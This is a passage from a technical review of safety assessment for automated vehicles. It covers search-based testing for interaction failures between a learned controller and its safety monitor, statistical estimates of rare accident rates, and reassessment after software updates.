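- Above 1 and up to 2, the branch has run, but the component has not replaced the responsible feature's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking.
- Above 0 and up to 1, it has done so, but the car has not yet violated the requirement. The score falls as the car gets closer to a violation.
- At 0, the car has violated the requirement while the component was overriding the feature responsible for it.

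The stages let the search make progress long before anything crashes. A genetic algorithm starts with varied random tests, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats. Because one simulation can take minutes, this algorithm kept only the test that came closest to solving each unsolved combination.

A violation counted as an interaction failure only if it disappeared when the responsible feature ran alone in the same test, which rules out failures caused by a fault inside a single feature. The table gives the average number of interaction failures found in 12 hours, over 20 repeats.

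| What guided the search | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Running every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches and closeness to a violation | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches, closeness and unsafe overriding | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Scoring the interaction itself more than doubled the number of failures found. IEE's experts reviewed four of the failures, picked at random, and agreed that all four were real interaction failures they had not known about. They also saw how to change the rules to prevent them. However, four is a small sample, the simulated world had only one car ahead, one pedestrian and one sign, and the tests ran on early design models instead of finished software. Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems*, went on to study how to repair such failures automatically. Repairing a rule is an update to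 the system, so the search has to run again afterwards.

### Autonomous vehicles that react to each other

Most simulation tests put one automated car among vehicles that follow a script. A scripted vehicle does not change its plan in response to the car under test, so these tests cannot produce failures that arise when vehicles adjust to each other. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an automated car avoids a scripted one. When a second automated car replaces the scripted one, with the same start and destination, the two collide.

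The testing tool EVITA fills a simulated road with several automated vehicles that each try to reach their own destination. It records an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned path from one moment to the next and something nearby, such as another vehicle or a traffic light, probably caused the change. One of the two driving systems tested with EVITA, the research planner FrenetiX, produces a new plan at every step, even when the old one would still work. So EVITA adds up the distances between matching points on FrenetiX's old and new plans, and counts a change only if the total exceeds a threshold. It then classifies each change by direction and size, for example as a large shift to the left.

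The search aims to produce many interactions, make them different from those in earlier scenarios, and use as few vehicles as possible so that failures are easier to diagnose. It does not aim to cause crashes. DoppelTest, the comparison tool, also uses several automated vehicles but searches directly for collisions and broken traffic rules.

On five suburban and motorway maps with FrenetiX, EVITA produced more interactions than DoppelTest. It also produced more kinds of collision on every map and more collisions in total on four of them. Cavaleri and colleagues define a kind of collision by the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle, which gives 968 possible kinds. On a city map with Apollo, an industrial-scale driving system from Baidu, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, while DoppelTest found 30 collisions of 4 kinds.

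They conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The Apollo results fit this poorly, because DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but much less varied collisions. Something else about EVITA's scenarios may have helped. Still, searching for interactions found crashes that a direct search for crashes had missed.

In one test, every vehicle ran a copy of the same driving system. On a real street, a robotaxi meets human drivers and other companies' vehicles, and two different systems may mispredict each other's movements in ways that two copies do not. Two copies may also share a behavior that causes problems, such as each waiting for the other to go first.

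In *MARL-OT*, Liang and Zheng (2025) train the surrounding vehicles to enclose the car under test, then use scripted manoeuvres such as cutting in or braking to try to provoke a mistake. The surrounding vehicles are not allowed to hit anything themselves. The method raised the rate of detected safety violations by up to 136% over an earlier technique. But ordinary drivers rarely cooperate to box in a car, so a team would still have to judge how likely each discovered situation is.

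### Why learned parts can't be checked one at a time

Searching whole systems takes a lot of work, so developers would prefer to check each part against its specification and trust the combination. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) explains why this fails for learned parts. It contrasts them with an ordinary program that works out a tax return in three steps: income, deductions and the written report. The tax rules determine the right output of each step for any input, so if the return is wrong, an engineer can find and correct the faulty step. The correction may expose a second bug, but that bug was already there and also violates a rule.

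Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down rules for what a component should do, and they judge a model by how often it does well on examples. They expect some wrong answers, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a bug. Two models that each do well on their own examples may do badly together, and no document shows which of them is at fault.

The main example, from a 2017 study by Nushi and colleagues, is a program that writes captions for photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, a second writes 500 possible sentences from the list, and a third picks the best. Given a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the program described a bear sitting on a computer, although there was no computer. After the researchers corrected the list by hand, the caption got worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. This was probably because the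 corrected list put more weight on the glasses, and the sentence-writing model rated glasses as more likely on a person than on a bear.

The comparison with a car is loose, because the captioning models pass their results down a chain, whereas a safety monitor can detect hazards through its own sensors. The essay also gives examples but does not measure how often such reversals happen. Still, in both systems, improving one part by its own measure can leave another part with cases it handles worse. Engineers can check a monitor's program against its specification, but they have no specification of the learned controller's remaining mistakes, so they have to run the two together to see which hazards reach the monitor.

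Kästner and colleagues still see value in building systems from parts. Ordinary software often has vague or wrong specifications too, and dividing it up usually works. They recommend testing the whole system and designing it to cope with conflicts that nobody foresaw. For example, if cruise control, emergency braking and the map all propose different speeds, the car can always take the lowest. That rule would prevent the dangerous override described earlier. It would not help when the controller and the monitor miss the same hazard, because no part of the car would then propose to brake, and it could make needless stops more common.

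### Aiming the search at the controller and its monitor

None of these studies searched for failures of a learned controller together with its monitor, or compared two versions of a controller. The staged score used for SafeDrive can be adapted to do both. The search would first find situations in which the controller crashes without the monitor, and then, among those, situations in which the monitor fails to prevent the crash.

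Run each scenario with the controller alone, and let d be the smallest gap in metres between the car and anything it could hit. If the car crashes, use the paired-replay method to run the scenario again with the monitor active, and let g be the smallest gap in that run. The search then tries to minimise

- 1 + d/(d + 1) if the controller avoids a crash by itself,
- g/(g + 1) if the controller would have crashed but the monitor prevents it,
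- 0 if the car crashes despite the monitor.

Dividing by d + 1 or g + 1 keeps each term between 0 and 1, as in the SafeDrive score. A controller that passes three metres from a pedestrian scores 1.75. If it would have hit the pedestrian but the monitor stops the car one metre short, the score is 0.5, and at a quarter of a metre it is 0.2. The search moves first towards the controller's mistakes and then towards those that the monitor only just corrects.

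Searching for near-crashes of the complete car would be simpler but less efficient. A competent controller may routinely pass parked cars with half a metre to spare, and such a search would spend much of its time on these passes. The staged score ranks them below any situation in which the monitor had to act.

Narrow rescues, in which the monitor stopped the car with little room to spare, are also good starting points for a closer search. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) take simulated drives without a crash and find the moments when another road user came close to the car's path. Their tool reruns a short clip around each moment with small changes, such as a different model of vehicle or a different steering angle for the nearest one. In the CARLA simulator, it exposed 129% more failures than picking moments at random and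 found them about 2.5 times faster. They tested one car in scripted traffic and did not treat a monitor separately, but the method would suit clips of narrow rescues.

The search should also reward variety, as EVITA does, or it may repeatedly return the same crash with slightly different fog. A team could describe each crash by the details suggested earlier for a crash log, such as the object hit and the closing speed, and favour combinations not yet found.

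Crashes that the monitor causes need a separate search, because a search using the score above cannot find them. This search looks for drives that the controller completes safely on its own but that end in a crash when the monitor is free to brake at every alert. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used the same test to separate interaction failures from faults in one feature. The test requires vehicles behind the car that react to its braking, so EVITA's approach of using automated vehicles for the surrounding traffic may be more useful than a script. Those vehicles would have to brake as late as human drivers sometimes do.

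To compare an old and a new controller, the team can keep the monitor the same and search for scenarios in which the new vehicle crashes and the old one does not. Any update that makes the vehicle less safe produces such scenarios. If the old controller avoided the crash without the monitor intervening, the new one has learned a new mistake. If the old controller made the same mistake but the monitor corrected it, the new one has probably made the hazard harder to correct, perhaps by approaching faster.

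Almost any retraining will produce some of these failure scenarios, and a search looks for them regardless of how often they would occur in traffic. Neither finding a few nor counting them therefore shows that the accident rate has gone up. The search adds hazards to the list, which the team can then look for in ordinary simulated driving and on the road.

If a team compares two versions of a vehicle only on scenarios in which the old one crashed, the new one will tend to look better even if it is equally dangerous, because those scenarios reflect the old version's weaknesses. The team should instead search for failures in each version with the same budget, then run both versions on all the scenarios found. Each scenario should run several times, because chance differences between simulator runs can otherwise be mistaken for differences between the controllers.

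### What an empty search proves

If a search finds no failures, there may be none to find, or the search may be poor. Huck and colleagues point out that their method can show that a safety rule fails but cannot guarantee safety.

The SafeDrive results show that a search that finds no failures can be misleading. The search guided only by branch coverage found an average of 0.4 failures per run in the first version. That is eight failures over 20 runs, so at least 12 runs found none. Each of those runs had exercised every branch of the integration component, so a developer could have reported 12 hours of testing with complete branch coverage and no failures. The best search found about six failures in the same software in the same time.

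A team can test a search by planting flaws and checking whether it finds them, as Huck and colleagues did with their workplace. For a car, the team might narrow the monitor's field of view or delay its braking by half a second. If the search misses these flaws, its failure to find others gives little reassurance. Finding them is weaker evidence about the search's quality, because real flaws may be subtler.

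A search can find failures only in the situations it can generate. If it simulates one pedestrian, it will never find a crash that happens because a second pedestrian makes the controller respond worse to the first. Scenario generators also produce some kinds of situation more often than others. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) used language models to design obstacle courses for a simulated robot. These courses caused more failures than random ones but covered fewer of the possible layouts. They contained only stationary obstacles, so they could not show how moving road users affect each other.

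When testing does turn up failures, their pattern gives some information about those still to come. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the method, which Good published in 1953. Sort the observed failures into kinds, and let n be the number of failures and f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. Then

probability that the next failure is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁/n

The probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is about f₁/n, where n is the number of recorded failures and f₁ is the number of kinds recorded exactly once. A failure picked at random from the record has probability f₁/n of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new given all the others. The next failure should be new about as often.

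Suppose ordinary simulated driving produces 100 crashes that the monitor failed to prevent, and that they fall into 12 kinds with these invented counts: 40, 22, 14, 8, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Four kinds occurred only once, so the chance that the next such crash will be of a new kind is about 4/100, or 4%. Because this estimate is based on only four crashes, anything from about 1% to 10% is plausible.

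The formula above estimates how often new kinds will turn up. To estimate how many kinds remain unseen, ecologists counting species often use a formula by Anne Chao. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, the number of unseen kinds is at least about f₁²/(2f₂). Here f₁ is 4 and f₂ is 2, which gives 16/4, or four more kinds. This is a rough minimum, since any number of kinds could be too rare to appear in 100 crashes.

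Both estimates assume that the crashes are independent random draws from the driving being assessed. A guided search breaks this assumption. A search that varies earlier crashes will produce repeats and make the unseen share look too small, while one that rewards novelty will produce many kinds of crash that appear only once and make it look too large. EVITA's 53 collisions therefore cannot be used for either estimate. The crashes have to come from ordinary driving, and the guided search has to be run separately.

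The result also depends on how the team defines a kind of crash. If the team groups the four single crashes under "other", no kind occurs exactly once and the estimated chance of a new kind drops to zero. If it draws very fine distinctions, nearly every crash becomes its own kind and the estimate approaches 100%. The team should settle the definitions before sorting the crashes. Even then, the estimate covers only crashes the simulator can produce, and it doesn't account for severity, so the unseen 4% could include the worst accidents.

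With no failures, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. A team with a good monitor can count hazardous situations instead of crashes, since the controller creates many more of them. If 500 hazards include ten kinds seen only once, about 2% of future hazards will be of kinds nobody has seen. Suppose the team has staged every listed kind and measured a coverage of 99.9%. The monitor would then miss 0.1% of the listed hazards, but its performance on the unseen 2% is unknown. If it missed all of those, there would be about 20 times as many accidents as the team expected. After retraining, the controller creates a different mix of hazards, so the team has to start the count again.

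## Estimating a rare accident rate, and what survives an update

A search for hazards shows what can go wrong, but a safety case usually also needs an estimate of how often it will. Developers can drive the vehicle and count accidents, but the worst accidents are so rare that even a long test may contain none. Developers also often update the software before a test is long enough. The rate is easiest to calculate for one fixed version of the vehicle in unchanging conditions.

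### How far one version has to drive

Let p be the highest acceptable probability of a death per mile. If a vehicle's true rate is exactly p, and each mile is independent of the others, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−pn). To claim a rate below p with 95% confidence, a tester needs a distance that such a vehicle would have at most a 5% chance of completing without a death:

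e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ (ln 20)/p ≈ 3/p

The 95% confidence level means that a vehicle with an accident rate exactly at the limit would wrongly pass the test one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular vehicle meets the limit.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made this type of calculation well known. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated vehicle would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

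Waymo, the largest operator, has now driven a distance of this order. It compared its crash rates with those of human drivers over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, and its 2026 article on the lessons of its driving gives a total of more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would average about 2.2 deaths over 200 million miles, with an 11% chance of causing none. Even a record without any deaths over that distance would therefore fall short of 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower than the human rate. The miles also come from many software versions and several cities. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo's service was open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026.

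Evidence about ordinary crashes accumulates much faster. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts the average for human drivers at three crashes per million miles. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would include about 170 crashes, enough for a fairly precise comparison if both counts use the same definition of a crash. However, fewer crashes don't necessarily mean fewer deaths, because the remaining crashes may be more dangerous.

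### Starting from partial confidence

The 3/p rule ignores everything engineers know about a vehicle before the test. Bayesian methods include it by starting from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible accident rate, and updating it as results come in. But when a test contains few accidents or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, deal with this through conservative Bayesian inference, which asks the assessor for only three numbers:

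- The engineering goal, ε, is the rate the developers aimed for. The worked example uses 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, 100 times better than human drivers.
- The prior confidence, θ, is the probability that the vehicle meets this goal, judged before road testing. In the example it is 90%.
- The lower limit is the best rate that current vehicle technology could possibly achieve. The example uses 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a burst tyre can kill someone even if the software is perfect.

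Infinitely many priors fit these three statements. The method uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. If the test contains no deaths, this worst-case prior has just two points. It puts the trusted 90% at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The other 10% goes just above p, because a vehicle that only narrowly fails the claim is the unsafe one most likely to get through the test without a death. After n miles,

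confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

To claim with 95% confidence that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver, the developer needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence, since the odds start at 9 to 1 and the test only has to raise them to 19 to 1. With a prior confidence of 10%, the distance would be 476 million miles. No amount of driving can support a claim that the death rate is below ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe it is that low.

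Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from relatively simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. In a car with a learned controller, that means relying on the monitor, whose coverage depends on the controller. They acknowledge in a footnote that the failures the safety subsystem has to handle change as the learned part changes, so they describe a constant accident rate as only a first approximation for a vehicle that is still being updated.

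If a single death occurred, the same inputs would require about 1.56 billion miles in total, some 22 times as many as before. The worst-case prior would then move the trusted 90% down to the lower limit, where a death is almost impossible, so the death would count as overwhelming evidence that the vehicle is one of the unsafe 10%. The total therefore depends heavily on the lower limit, which had no effect while there were no deaths. Raising that limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹¹ would reduce the total to about 710 million miles.

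The worst-case prior also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that the most cautious prior for claiming that a rate lies below a limit is not the most cautious one for estimating the expected rate. An assessor who uses either prior for the other purpose will get an overly optimistic answer.

### Popov's objections and the reply

In his April 2026 talk, Popov objected that a single accident rate for all driving makes little sense when a car may be far more likely to crash in heavy rain than on a sunny day. He compared conservative Bayesian inference with a model that has a separate rate for each driving condition. With no accidents, the conservative method was slightly more optimistic than his model. After two accidents in 500 miles, it was so pessimistic that he considered it useless in practice. He also said it is unrealistic to assume an accident-free record,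 because NHTSA's June 2022 report listed 130 crashes within a year involving vehicles with automated driving systems.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, respond to the first criticism. The conservative method guarantees the most cautious result only among priors combined with the same evidence and statistical model. Popov's model also used the driving condition of each mile, and they argue that the conservative method would have given the more cautious result if it had used that information too.

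This keeps the mathematics valid but leaves most of the practical problem. An assessor who records only total miles and total accidents may be less conservative than one who keeps better records. Salako and Muhammad show this themselves with a monitor that can fail either by missing a hazard or by intervening needlessly. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who knows which type of failure it was needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore the original confidence, while one who ignores the type needs only about a thousandth as many and so may trust the monitor far too soon. If the evidence leaves open the possibility that one type of failure is practically impossible in a good monitor, no number of correct decisions is enough. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for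 every possible split of failures between the two types and using the lowest.

They do not dispute that the method is very pessimistic after an accident. Zhao and colleagues had defended this pessimism on public safety grounds, because ordinary priors can contain unintended optimistic assumptions. That defence is reasonable for a decision made before deployment, but it is less helpful for a large fleet, which will have accidents however good it is. Its operator needs a method that can distinguish a tolerable number of accidents from an intolerable one.

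Treating each mile as independent is another weakness. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that an assessor can build doubt about independence into the conservative calculation. Salako and Muhammad illustrate that, with such doubt, confidence first rises as a failure-free record grows but eventually falls towards zero, because the assumptions don't rule out that a long run of easy conditions explains the successes.

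### Separate rates for each driving condition

Popov's alternative weights the accident rate in each condition by that condition's share of the driving, and updates both the rates and the shares as the cars drive more miles. His example has five unnamed conditions and five cars that each drive 100 miles without an accident. The accident rates are invented, and are far too high for real cars to keep the example small. The table shows what his starting assumptions imply for the fleet before and after the 500 miles.

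| Condition | Expected share before | Accidents per 1,000 miles before | Miles driven | Expected share after | Accidents per 1,000 miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.64 | 127 | 22.8% | 4.67 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.49 | 123 | 22.2% | 2.16 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.33 | 109 | 24.8% | 1.24 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.00 | 76 | 17.7% | 1.86 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.49 | 65 | 12.5% | 2.15 |
| Overall | 100% | 2.29 | 500 | 100% | 2.45 |

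The initial belief about condition 1 is equivalent to a record of two accidents in 301 miles. Another 127 miles without an accident make it two in 428, so the estimated rate falls from 6.64 to 4.67 per 1,000 miles. The rates in the other conditions also fall. But the cars spent a quarter of their miles in condition 1, the most dangerous of the five, instead of the expected tenth. The overall estimate therefore rises by 7% even though there were no accidents. If the share of miles in each condition had been as expected, the overall estimate would have fallen to 1.95 per 1,000 miles. In a model with a single rate, the estimate can only fall after 500 accident-free miles, so it would not have reflected the shift toward condition 1.

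An individual car can differ even more from the average. One of the five drove 45 of its 100 miles in condition 1. Using only that car's record would raise its estimate to 3.00 accidents per 1,000 miles. Popov recommends combining the car's own mix of conditions with the accident rates learned from the whole fleet, which gives 2.57. Before entering a new city, an operator can likewise apply the current rates to the mix of conditions expected there.

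The drawback is that each condition needs its own evidence. Snow at night might account for one mile in 1,000, so a fleet would have to drive 1,000 times as far to learn as much about it as about driving in general. Splitting by condition also accounts only for changes outside the car. Two hazards that require different responses from the monitor can occur on the same street in the same weather, so a retrained controller can change the accident rate in every condition while the mix of conditions stays the same.

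### A model of road hazards

Engineers can calculate the probability of accidents from a model of how they happen, instead of counting them. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) did this with researchers from Intel in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*. Their model has eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether its speed is above or below 15 metres per second, and whether it is braking. The car moves between these states at random, at rates taken from recordings of human drivers.

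Braking represents a hazard, such as a car slowing down ahead, so accidents can happen only in the four braking states. When the car enters one of them, its perception system either detects the hazard at once or misses it briefly. The "driving policy", which decides how to respond, can then fail even if perception worked. An accident is serious at high speed and minor at low speed, and either kind ends the run. The team calculated the probability of an accident over periods of up to 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving.

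With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in every braking state, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours was more than 3% (1.2% for serious accidents and slightly over 2% for minor ones). With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, the probability was well below 1%. When the team varied perception and the policy together, the accident probability depended almost entirely on the policy's failure rate after timely detection. Perception mattered little, partly because of the assumption that the car eventually notices every hazard and cannot crash before it does.

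Popov and colleagues regard 3% as poor, although it is better than their benchmark for average human driving in Germany, about 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, or nearly 9% over the same period. Their model leaves out accidents that even perfect automation could not avoid, and they expect the real target to be stricter than the human average.

The unit of the failure rate greatly affects the estimated accident probability. The 3% result makes sense if 10⁻⁵ is a rate per hour spent in braking states, like the other rates in the model, and the car spends about a third of its time in those states. Popov's earlier motorway model gave a far higher accident probability with a smaller figure because it applied the figure to each hazard. An assessor who copies a target from such a model has to check whether it applies per hour or per hazard.

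The model can help set a target for the policy and show where failures do the most harm. It cannot reveal unexpected problems, because it treats the safety monitor as part of the policy, with a single failure rate for both. To reveal them, it would need separate failure rates for the controller and the monitor for each kind of hazard, updated after each retraining. The transition rates between states would also need checking, because they describe human drivers, and an automated car may brake more or less often.

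### Accelerated testing in simulation

A developer can estimate a rare accident rate faster by making dangerous events more common in simulation than on the road. Liu, Wang and colleagues start with simulated traffic based on recordings of real drivers, then make the surrounding vehicles take risky actions more often. They correct for this with importance sampling, the reweighting method that DeepMind also used in its search for rare failures. If a dangerous cut-in happens once every 10,000 miles in real traffic and once every 100 miles in the test, each resulting crash counts as one hundredth of a crash.

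The estimate is right on average, but only for the simulated traffic. If real drivers do something that the traffic model never produces, no weighting can account for it. The method also mainly adds risky moves by other road users, so mistakes the controller makes in calm traffic may turn up no faster than in ordinary simulation. This could be a serious limitation, because Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

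In the 2025 version of the work, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times their figure for human drivers. At that rate, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so accelerated testing is hardly necessary. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works at one crash per million miles, where developers need it most. The test treats the vehicle as a black box, which helps when updates are frequent. It includes the monitor automatically, and a developer can repeat it with the same simulated traffic after retraining the controller.

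### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

All these estimates apply to one version of a system. Salako and Muhammad state that their results hold only between significant updates, which they take to include further training. Developers would like to carry over some of the old version's record, on the grounds that the new version is an improvement.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how far a belief that the new system is no worse than the old one supports confidence in its reliability. The calculation is meant for systems such as reactor shutdown software, which must respond correctly to every demand. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Without any tests of the new system, its worst-case expected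 failure probability is 11%, because the remaining doubt includes the possibility that it always fails. Ten successful tests reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. After that it hardly improves, and it never falls below 0.1%, the limit the assessor trusted for the old system.

This floor disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the old system might be perfect, in Littlewood and Rushby's sense of never failing. If the assessor also puts the probability of perfection at 50%, 10,000 successful tests reduce the worst case to 0.0037%. In a car, a monitor's program may be perfect, but the whole vehicle certainly isn't, so an assessor could use this argument only for a narrow claim about the monitor.

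Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to use the old system's estimated distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, after 100,000 successful tests, this prior gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the true worst case is 26 in a million.

An improvement to the development process can make testing less informative. If the old process produced some excellent systems and some terrible ones, a long run of successes in testing would point to an excellent one, because terrible systems fail quickly. A new process that turns every terrible system into a mediocre one makes no system worse. But mediocre systems often survive the same tests, so a long run of successes becomes weaker evidence of excellence.

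Zhao and colleagues applied the same thinking to vehicles. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim in their earlier example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, far more than the 69 million needed to assess a version from scratch. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the assessment from scratch starts with 90% confidence that the version itself meets the engineering goal, while the other starts only with the knowledge that the new version is probably no worse than the old.

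A longer record for the old version does not always help. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the miles the new version needs fall at first as the old version accumulates safe miles, but later rise without limit. An enormous record shows that the old version was extremely safe and therefore hard to match, so the small initial doubt that the new version might be worse becomes the main concern.

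### How an unwelcome surprise undermines the claim of improvement

Salako and colleagues also list reasons to believe a system has improved. Engineers may have removed known defects, although some fixes introduce new ones. They may have used a better development process, although a good process occasionally has a bad result. The strongest case is adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system. The new system can then fail only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so it cannot be less safe.

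Retraining a controller leaves the monitor unchanged, but the new vehicle can fail in situations the old one handled. The belief in improvement has to apply to the controller and monitor together, but developers usually have evidence only about the controller. In the simulated-car experiment, a developer who relied on such evidence and the old coverage figure would have accepted C5 as an improvement and underestimated the vehicle's crash rate by 39%.

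Trends in how often human drivers take over from the automated system have a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts of these trends useful for planning but not for safety claims.

A better basis for the belief, following Salako and colleagues, is how often similar past updates made the complete vehicle less safe. The company in the earlier example, which tested 20 updates thoroughly and found none harmful, could conclude only that the chance of harm per update was below about 14%. If an assessor took 86% as the confidence that the next update is no worse, the formula from Zhao and colleagues would require about 140 million new miles, no fewer than an assessment from scratch.

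### Options at each update

Some evidence remains valid after retraining. The mix of roads and weather stays the same if the car keeps driving in the same places, and so do the simulated traffic and the list of known hazards. But the measured hazard rate, monitor coverage and accident rate describe the old controller, so the developer has to measure them again or find another way to limit the risk.

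Testing the new controller with the monitor, in simulation and then on the road, provides the evidence the safety case needs. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one hazard in 1,000 requires it to handle about 3,000 hazards without a miss. If the new controller creates one hazard every 10,000 hours, that takes about 30 million hours of simulated driving, unless accelerated testing shortens it.

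Road driving cannot provide the same precision. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year and is updated monthly covers about 8 million miles with each version, roughly 3% of the distance Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. At the human crash rate, it would have about 25 crashes over that distance. A developer who knows the old rate well and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would then detect a 50% increase about three times in four, but a 10% increase only about one time in eight. Reassessment therefore depends mostly on simulation, and fails if the simulator is wrong about the hazards the new controller creates.

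To test for non-regression by hazard class, the developer stages the same hazards for the old and new vehicles and rejects the update if any class gets worse. With 300 cases in each of 50 classes, this takes 15,000 short runs per version, much less work than simulating millions of hours. A class with no misses in 300 cases has a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, two or three of the 50 classes will appear worse by chance on average, so the developer needs to rerun any class that appears worse before rejecting the update.

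More seriously, staged hazards do not show how often the new controller creates each kind of hazard. A vehicle can pass all 50 tests and still be more dangerous because it now gets into the worst kind twice as often. Developers may also tune the controller to a fixed set of tests until passing is weak evidence of safety. Replacing some of the tests at each update helps, as long as both the old and new controllers run the new ones.

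Engineers can also change the monitor. If the failures that remain after retraining mostly involve pedestrians who step out from the side, a wider sensor view or earlier braking may restore the monitor's coverage. This is the only option that repairs the problem instead of measuring or containing it. It also takes a lot of work, because engineers have to verify the monitor again and justify again any claim that its program is perfect. If the controller and monitor change at the same time, it is harder to tell which caused a new failure.

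A developer can avoid some of this confusion by first adding the new protection to the old controller. The argument that extra protection cannot make an unchanged system less safe then almost applies. It applies fully to a reactor, where an unnecessary shutdown is usually safe, but not to a car, which can be hit from behind if it brakes unnecessarily. The developer therefore still has to measure false interventions, and later has to assess the retrained controller separately.

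In a **staged release**, the developer puts the update on a few vehicles first and adds more as safe miles accumulate. Salako and Muhammad point to a method by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini called "confidence bootstrapping", which uses safe operation so far to calculate a cautious lower bound on the chance of getting through the next period without a failure. Each safe stage then supports a slightly larger one. Releasing in stages limits the harm from a badly flawed update. If an update raised the crash rate to ten times the human average, a first stage of 100,000 miles would have about three crashes on average, with a 95% chance of at least one, whereas the full fleet in the earlier example would have about 250 in a month.

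A staged rollout delays the update, and the operator has to run two versions side by side. People near the first vehicles also bear a risk that nobody has yet measured well. Results from early stages can easily mislead if the operator chooses quiet streets or good weather, because the full fleet drives in a different mix of conditions. A small stage will not reveal a modest increase in crashes, let alone in deaths.

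The four options work best when applied from least to most expensive. Non-regression tests can screen out a bad update within days, before anyone pays for a full reassessment of the pair. Changing the monitor is worthwhile if the tests or the reassessment find a weakness, and a staged release limits the damage from any weakness they miss.

The developer should also decide before the first stage what to do after a serious accident. Zhao and colleagues describe a company that blames a death on bad luck and asks to keep testing the same version. In their example, if the death came after 69 million miles, the company would have to drive about 1.5 billion more without another. Finding and fixing the cause is usually more realistic, but the fix is another update, and the new version starts with no miles of its own.

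## Writing interaction failures into the safety case

After measuring a retrained controller together with its monitor, a developer still has to turn the results into an argument that someone else can check. A bad argument about an update can be hard to spot because its conclusion may be false even when every other statement in it is true.

### A flawed argument

Suppose a developer retrains the controller, leaves the monitor unchanged and writes the following, with invented figures:

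1. The monitor prevents 99% of the accidents that the controller would otherwise cause. In simulation it prevented 9,900 out of 10,000.
2. The new controller gets into 100 hazardous situations per million kilometres, 30% fewer than the old controller's 143.
3. Therefore the new vehicle is safer than the old one.

With the old controller, the monitor missed 1% of 143 hazards per million kilometres, which gives 1.43 accidents. If its coverage with the new controller is 98%, the new vehicle has 2 accidents over the same distance, 40% more. The two accident rates are equal at about 98.6% coverage, so the conclusion holds only if coverage fell by less than half a percentage point. The argument includes no evidence that the fall was this small.

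The safety case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, can expose such gaps. In their notation, each step from evidence to a claim, or from one claim to another, has a "side claim" that justifies the step. They note that people often leave side claims out to save space, although a real safety case needs them. The missing side claim here is that the monitor's coverage is at least 98.6% with the new controller, and if the developer writes it down, readers can see that nothing supports it.

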